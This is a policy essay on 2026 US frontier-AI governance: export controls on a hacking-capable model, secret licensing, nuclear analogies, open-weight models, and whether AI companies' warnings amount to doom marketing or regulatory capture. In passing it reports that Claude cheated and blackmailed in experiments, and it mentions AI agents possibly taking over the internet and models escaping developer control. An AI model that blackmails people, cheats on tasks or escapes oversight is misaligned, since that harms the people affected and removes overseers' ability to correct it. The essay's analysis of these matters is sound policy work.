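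The government could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from the program to its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

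### Licensing without published rules

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events created a licensing system. He made the fuller argument in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a company can't treat a request as optional, even if the order calls it voluntary. In a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the government's framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

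Conner worries most about favouritism. Officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Some people on the right also see the programme as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it "de facto involuntary". The White House has kept the finished framework secret, according to De Mooy (2026). The group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

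The administration has a reasonable defence. AI models became good at hacking faster than Congress could pass a law, and officials had few options between asking companies to cooperate voluntarily and using export controls. Publishing the tests would show attackers what to look for and let companies train their models to pass. The delays were short, with only 12 days between the preview of GPT-5.6 and its approval. Even Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the cybersecurity concern may have been legitimate.

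But this defence justifies keeping the tests secret, not the whole framework. Tax authorities publish the tax code but not how they choose whom to audit. The government could similarly disclose who decides, how long a review can take and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government checks for loss of control at all.

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes an agency that would normally review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it could review a specific claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, but it would have to publish written findings within 30 days, after an independent check. A narrow flaw would require only a patch and monitoring. If Anthropic was right about Fable's flaw, the model could have stayed on sale under this scheme.

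Rasser would build such an agency around the federal testing centre, CAISI, but it would need far more people. CAISI had about 30 staff in July and had received roughly $30 million since 2024.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon conference that it would not be misplaced to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*. If he is right, the obvious model for AI law is the system of treaties and inspections that has limited the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

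| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium for every bomb | Many advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run it |
| Detectability | Reactors, enrichment plants and tests leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Ownership | States own the weapons | Private companies own most leading models |
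| Copying | Another bomb needs more material | Another copy needs only storage |
| Civilian value | Power stations can run on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb | The model that fixes software flaws can also exploit them |

The biggest difference between AI and other dual-use goods is that a model can be copied, and controlling chips can't retrieve a model that someone has already copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours.

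Nuclear verification methods apply better to AI training. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and compare it with a country's records, looking for a discrepancy of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what one bomb requires. Inspectors could likewise count the 30,000 chips in the earlier example, which would use about as much electricity as a town, and check the company's account of how it uses them. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, and inspectors looking for training runs of 10^26 operations would have missed DeepSeek.

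Private ownership makes inspection easier in one respect, because a government can put inspectors into a company on its own territory, as it does at nuclear power stations, without asking a rival state's permission. Getting two rival governments to accept each other's inspectors is much harder. The nuclear treaties offered most countries help with civilian power in return for inspections and a promise not to build bombs. Access to advanced chips might be a similar incentive for AI, though it would tempt China less as China's own chips improved.

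The lesson from nuclear power that carries over best is that an accident at one careless company can ruin the others. American reactor operators realised this after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though rising costs and weak demand had begun to stop orders before the accident. AI companies have the same reason to worry about a careless rival. Mark Zuckerberg overlooks this when he argues for leaving safety to each company.

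Deterrence is less suited to AI than to nuclear weapons. When nuclear deterrence worked, it was because governments with nuclear weapons wanted to survive and knew who would retaliate. The threat of retaliation also gives a government a reason not to launch an AI-assisted attack, but it does not deter an AI system that no government controls.

### Models that anyone can download

The dual-use label matters most for open-weight models, because their makers cannot monitor how people use them or switch them off. In his order, Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, for advice on these models. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA judged them by marginal risk, the danger they add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models and recommended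 that the government keep monitoring them.

This is a sensible test for a single release, but each release changes the baseline for the next. If every new model were 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, none would look alarming, but after ten releases the danger would be about 2.6 times as great (1.1^10). A government using the test would also need to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

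American export law exempts published software, so it gives officials less power over open-weight models than over closed ones. This is awkward because Fable, a closed model, had filters, monitoring and an off switch. The rule that Trump rescinded in 2025 also exempted published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

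Courts might strike down a new law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Supreme Court's recent decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. One difficulty is that weights might count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

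Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap held, a model as good at hacking as Fable, which Commerce restricted in June, would be free to download between October 2026 and January 2027. The restriction could at most have given defenders a few months to repair their systems.

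Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models rather than leave open-weight development to China. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Chinmayi Sharma (2026) compares China's free models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, arguing that giving the models away creates a dependence China can profit from. Dependence on a rival state is a reasonable concern, but it is a different danger from misuse. A terrorist could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

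Beijing hasn't decided what to do either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech called for openness and then immediately for security and control. In October China proposed its own export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets this as a signal that Beijing could stop the supply, not a decision to do so. Restrictions meant to keep valuable technology at home would not be evidence that China feared losing control of AI.

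### Shared danger and national advantage

When governments on both sides of the Pacific call AI dangerous, they are partly discussing who will own it. Critics of the dual-use label think it encourages this. Export law sorts people by nationality, which can work badly when the danger is shared, as the letter of 12 June shows. As written, the letter barred the British institute that had helped to test Fable's safeguards, as well as Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. Some European lawmakers called the letter a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI, which would add competitors to the race.

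The dual-use label also favours secrecy. Tech Policy Press argues that the June order strengthens intelligence agencies and a handful of companies, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for them. Security agencies want the technology too. Three days after signing the order, Trump told them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. He also told them to ensure these systems were controllable, but an agency that depends on a model has less reason to report that it can't control it.

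Defenders of the security agencies reply that nobody else can act quickly. The government restricted Fable within about a day of hearing from Amazon, while Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law and the European Commission had to wait until August for its enforcement powers. The agencies also know which systems foreign hackers are attacking, and can test a model against secret information that civilian regulators are not allowed to see.

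This is a good argument for letting security officials issue the first order, but not for letting them make the final decision. Rasser's temporary orders would keep most of the speed while making the government justify them to an independent evaluator and a court. Foreign testers such as the British institute could take part in the later review, if the law allowed it.

A security frame does not rule out cooperation. Security officials on both sides helped negotiate the Cold War's nuclear treaties because each government had concluded that the other's weapons, and an accidental war, threatened its own people. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 rests on the same reasoning. But the first treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear testing came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, whereas Dario Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might be able to take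 over the internet within six to twelve months.

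## Whether the warning serves the companies that give it

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens the government into writing rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Other critics think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

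Critics often charge that the warning is both advertising and an attempt at regulatory capture, but the two charges are hard to reconcile. Advertising should make people want more AI, whereas capture works only if people are frightened enough to restrict it. There is little evidence that talk of extinction has helped sell AI. AI companies have tried to shape the law, but they have more often asked for weak rules for everyone than for rules that would drive out small competitors.

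### "Doom marketing"

In June 2026 Anthropic published its post on the option of slowing down, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so capable that they were dangerous. According to Axios, critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI give such warnings to raise their valuations. Axios's journalists disagree, because the dozens of people they had spoken to inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months.

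It is plausible that the warning serves the companies that give it, because a company that says its model can break into most of the world's software is also saying that the model is very good at programming. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse, which brought it far more publicity than an ordinary research paper would have. It released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed.

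A company that sincerely believed its warnings would disclose embarrassing faults in its AI as well as flattering dangers, such as excessive power. It would sound at least as worried in private as in public, and would keep warning even after the warnings began to cost it money. A company that used danger only as an advertisement would talk only about the flattering dangers, and most dramatically to investors.

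Anthropic's record mostly looks like that of a sincere company. It has disclosed that Claude cheated and blackmailed in experiments, which is unlikely to help sell it as an office assistant. It mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, although investors would have been the obvious audience for hype. Jacob Coxon said that executives toned down their fears for the press. The timing of the June post is weak evidence either way, because Amodei also published warnings in January, September and November. He dates his work on AI risk to 2016, years before he had a company to promote.

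A reputation for caution is still good for business. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says customers sometimes respond similarly. This gives companies a commercial motive to be careful and to be seen as careful, but a weaker one to tell people that their product might kill them.

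### Looking for the effect on sales and share prices

Anthropic's revenue is a crude test. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures that put the company's annualized revenue at $65 billion in August, up from $47 billion in May. The August figure was more than seven times the level at the end of 2025, which implies a level of about $9 billion then. Annualized revenue grew roughly fivefold in the first five months of the year, and by 38 per cent in the next three.

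Anthropic's slowdown post and the essay in which Amodei wrote of "a threat to humanity" both appeared in June, and the company grew more slowly after them than before. This does not show that the warnings put customers off, because export controls interrupted sales of the company's best models that month, and no company can keep growing fivefold every five months. But slower growth is not what one would expect if the warnings had worked as advertising, and the report that Kahn cites attributes the company's growth to demand for its coding tools.

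Share prices are even weaker evidence. Anthropic was still private in September, so Coxon's post could not have affected its share price. The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that they fell below the offer price within a week but had recovered strongly by early December. Too much happened in those weeks for anyone to attribute the swings to a warning. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would compare the shares of listed AI developers, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, with the rest of the market in the hours after each major warning.

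Some of Amodei's critics believe that his warnings have hurt the industry. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei was turning the public against AI, and that this made business harder and fed opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause of the public's distrust, and that companies had yet to deliver on promises such as curing cancer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. If Baker is right about the cause, the warnings were very bad advertising to voters, though they might still impress military leaders or investors.

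### What Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers have left AI companies over safety, but after years there, and presumably with their shares.

His resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and kept the money. The evidence is not perfect, though, since he still has shares in OpenAI, whose valuation would also benefit if talk of extinction were good marketing. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which disgruntled employees don't usually say.

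His sacrifice is much weaker evidence of what his former bosses believe, since they kept their shares. Executives could share a sincere employee's fear or use it for marketing. Kahn also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. That decision is better evidence of what executives believe, because a pause delays future products and a company that wanted only publicity could have issued a statement.

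### Rules that only large firms can meet

Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, makes the capture argument at length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He imagines drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug reaches the market. In his view, Anthropic could do the same to smaller AI developers. Only rich companies could afford the independent tests that Amodei wants, and a ten-person start-up could not hire the staff to comply with complicated rules. Commercial users would then have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

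Miller also counts Amodei's support for controls on chip exports as part of the scheme, but it fits poorly because the controls mainly hurt Chinese laboratories and the American companies that would like to sell them chips. He objects that the controls have strengthened China's chip industry. That is a reason to think them unwise, but it is not evidence that they protect Anthropic from competition.

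Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026. He called Amodei's proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues while China raced ahead. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

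This is a good reply to Miller. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws start at $500 million in annual revenue, so his ten-person start-up would be exempt. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to ask for an exemption that covers nearly all of them.

But exemptions do less for a company that has just outgrown them. Suppose that writing a framework, paying auditors and staffing an incident team costs $10 million a year, whatever the company's size:

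- at $500 million of revenue, the cost is 10 ÷ 500 = 2 per cent;
- at Anthropic's $65 billion, it is 10 ÷ 65,000 ≈ 0.015 per cent.

The burden is 130 times as heavy for the smaller company, which is also the one most likely to become a serious rival. Computing also gets cheaper, so a training run that only the largest companies can afford today may be within reach of a medium-sized company in five years. A law with a threshold set in computing power would then cover that company unless somebody raised the threshold. Sacks has warned that such a threshold could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

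Open-weight models are another difficulty, because a company that publishes its weights cannot monitor its users or withdraw a faulty model, however large its budget. A rule requiring either would be routine for Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Whether the rules do so depends on how they are drafted, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the drafting because open-weight models are its cheapest competition.

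Regulation that the public wants also often imposes costs that favour large firms. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The size of the advantage matters, and so does whether the rules make anyone safer.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

A company trying to capture its regulators would support rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and try to weaken rules that would constrain it. A company that sincerely believed the warning would ask for rules that bind the leading AI companies most, and would still support them when a particular bill became inconvenient. OpenAI has mostly failed to act as a sincere company would.

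In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, TIME magazine published a paper OpenAI had sent the previous year to European officials drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Regulating uses instead of models would have put most of the duties on OpenAI's customers, though there is a respectable case for that approach. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The final Act still imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

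OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. The following year, while legislators were debating the milder SB 53, it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These actions resemble those of an ordinary company that would like fewer rules, rather than one that wants strict rules to keep others out. Its warnings about superintelligence don't seem to have changed that preference.

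Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 so that the state could not punish companies before any harm had happened, and they weakened the bill. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which many in the industry still opposed.

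Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts in its favour, but it required little sacrifice. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost Meta or xAI. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and exempting small developers doesn't prevent it when the rivals are large. The law also makes careless companies more careful, which Anthropic would want if its warning were sincere, so both self-interest and sincere concern would lead it to support the bill.

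### Rival money in the midterms

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also gave large sums. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stricter rules.

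*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to the group, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because money that pays for the non-profit's other work can free other donations for campaigning.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42 per cent of it on this contest. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

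Both networks then took fewer risks. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so the results partly reflect a poor election for Republicans and are not a clear measure of voters' views on AI safety.

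Such groups can also make their influence look greater than it is. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves, claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A legislator who fears such a network may be reacting to races that its candidates would have won without its help.

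OpenAI's president used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund a campaign against the kind of state law that his company's warnings seem to support. Anthropic funded people who want rules that would bind Anthropic. It might have done so out of sincere concern, or because it expected to cope with those rules better than its rivals.

### Influence without a moat

Researchers who study industry influence worry more about having too few rules than about strict rules that favour incumbents. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Most feared that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 cited direct advocacy and 10 cited influence over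 academic research. The study collected opinions from a small group and did not measure what lobbying achieved.

More recent evidence suggests the same. Leach's study of Senate hearings found that most witnesses came from the technology industry. Sledge cites the campaign-finance group Public Citizen, which describes super PACs such as Leading the Future as a new model of corporate campaigning, in which an industry builds a huge fund to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties.

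Exemptions don't answer the part of the regulatory capture charge that concerns agenda-setting. Senators who learn about AI from its developers may come to share the developers' idea of a reasonable rule. Amodei, Altman and Musk can get a hearing whenever they like, and a company that offers finished legislative text has a great advantage over a campaigner with a list of complaints.

### Anthropic's draft bill

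On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above a threshold like California's (50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage), through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

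Safety advocates thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the audit bill already before the House. Hashim (2026) explains why in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Evaluators would not need a licence, so they might compete to offer companies what the lawyer Charlie Bullock called "the least bothersome audits". Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm to the developer and its users from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving it on sale.

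The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so any tightening would have needed another Act of Congress. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". But Hashim thought some parts improved on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

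None of this would have kept small competitors out. The draft would have protected every frontier developer from the government, including Anthropic, which had reason to want protection after the export-control letter of June. That makes a requirement to convince a judge defensible. It is harder to see why a frightened company would want to take the same power away from the states, or to freeze the federal rules while expecting AI to change drastically within a year or two. Anthropic's draft also set no high standards for models, although Amodei had written in June that models failing such standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported.

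Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that lawmakers had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening offer tends to become the starting point for compromise. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the passage on state laws. In early December Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone further than it was meant to, and that he would join the lobbying in person.

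By then he had published his proposal for legal speed limits and a managed pace at the frontier, which would constrain Anthropic far more than the October draft would. The draft will look like a mistake if Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress for these measures in detail and keep asking when a weaker bill looks likely to pass. If they settle early for something like the draft, the critics will have been right that Anthropic put its own interests first.

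### The lawsuit over the slowdown

A joint slowdown could serve the companies even without regulation. If every leading developer improved its models more slowly, each could spend less on computing and still keep its customers. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country, who they say would get less for their money.

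The plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, because similar behaviour by competitors is not enough under American law. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day looks suspicious, but they did it in public, and none of them committed his company to a slower pace. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, a safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

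Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude to stifle competition. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

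Antitrust guidance might be enough for part of what the companies want. The Justice Department can tell a company in writing whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and in 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Exchanging test methods or warnings about escaped agents would be similar, but agreeing on how fast to train new models would not, because AI companies compete largely on how quickly their products improve.

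If Congress limited the speed of AI development, companies could slow down without this difficulty, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. A company that wants a slowdown for the public's sake should prefer a legal limit with outside inspectors to a private agreement, and Amodei's November proposal is closer to the legal limit.

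### Motive and truth

Whether the warning serves AI companies does not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a company can benefit from a warning that is true. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes.

A motive does change how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a danger is real, and a sincere company would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the estimate to

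(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent.

A company that profits from alarm might give the warning 90 per cent of the time either way. The estimate then stays at

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10 per cent.

Proof that a company has a selfish motive for warning of extinction is therefore a reason to disregard the warning, but not to think extinction less likely than before the warning was given. Even if Sacks is entirely right about Anthropic's motives, that does not make the danger smaller.

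Coxon's lost shares are evidence about whether people inside the companies believe their own warnings, and the revenue figures are evidence about whether the warnings are profitable. The lobbying record and the draft bill help readers judge whether a particular law would protect the public or the industry, which matters even if the danger is real. Readers who trust none of the companies can still assess the danger using the forecasters, RAND and Bengio's review, none of which sells AI models.
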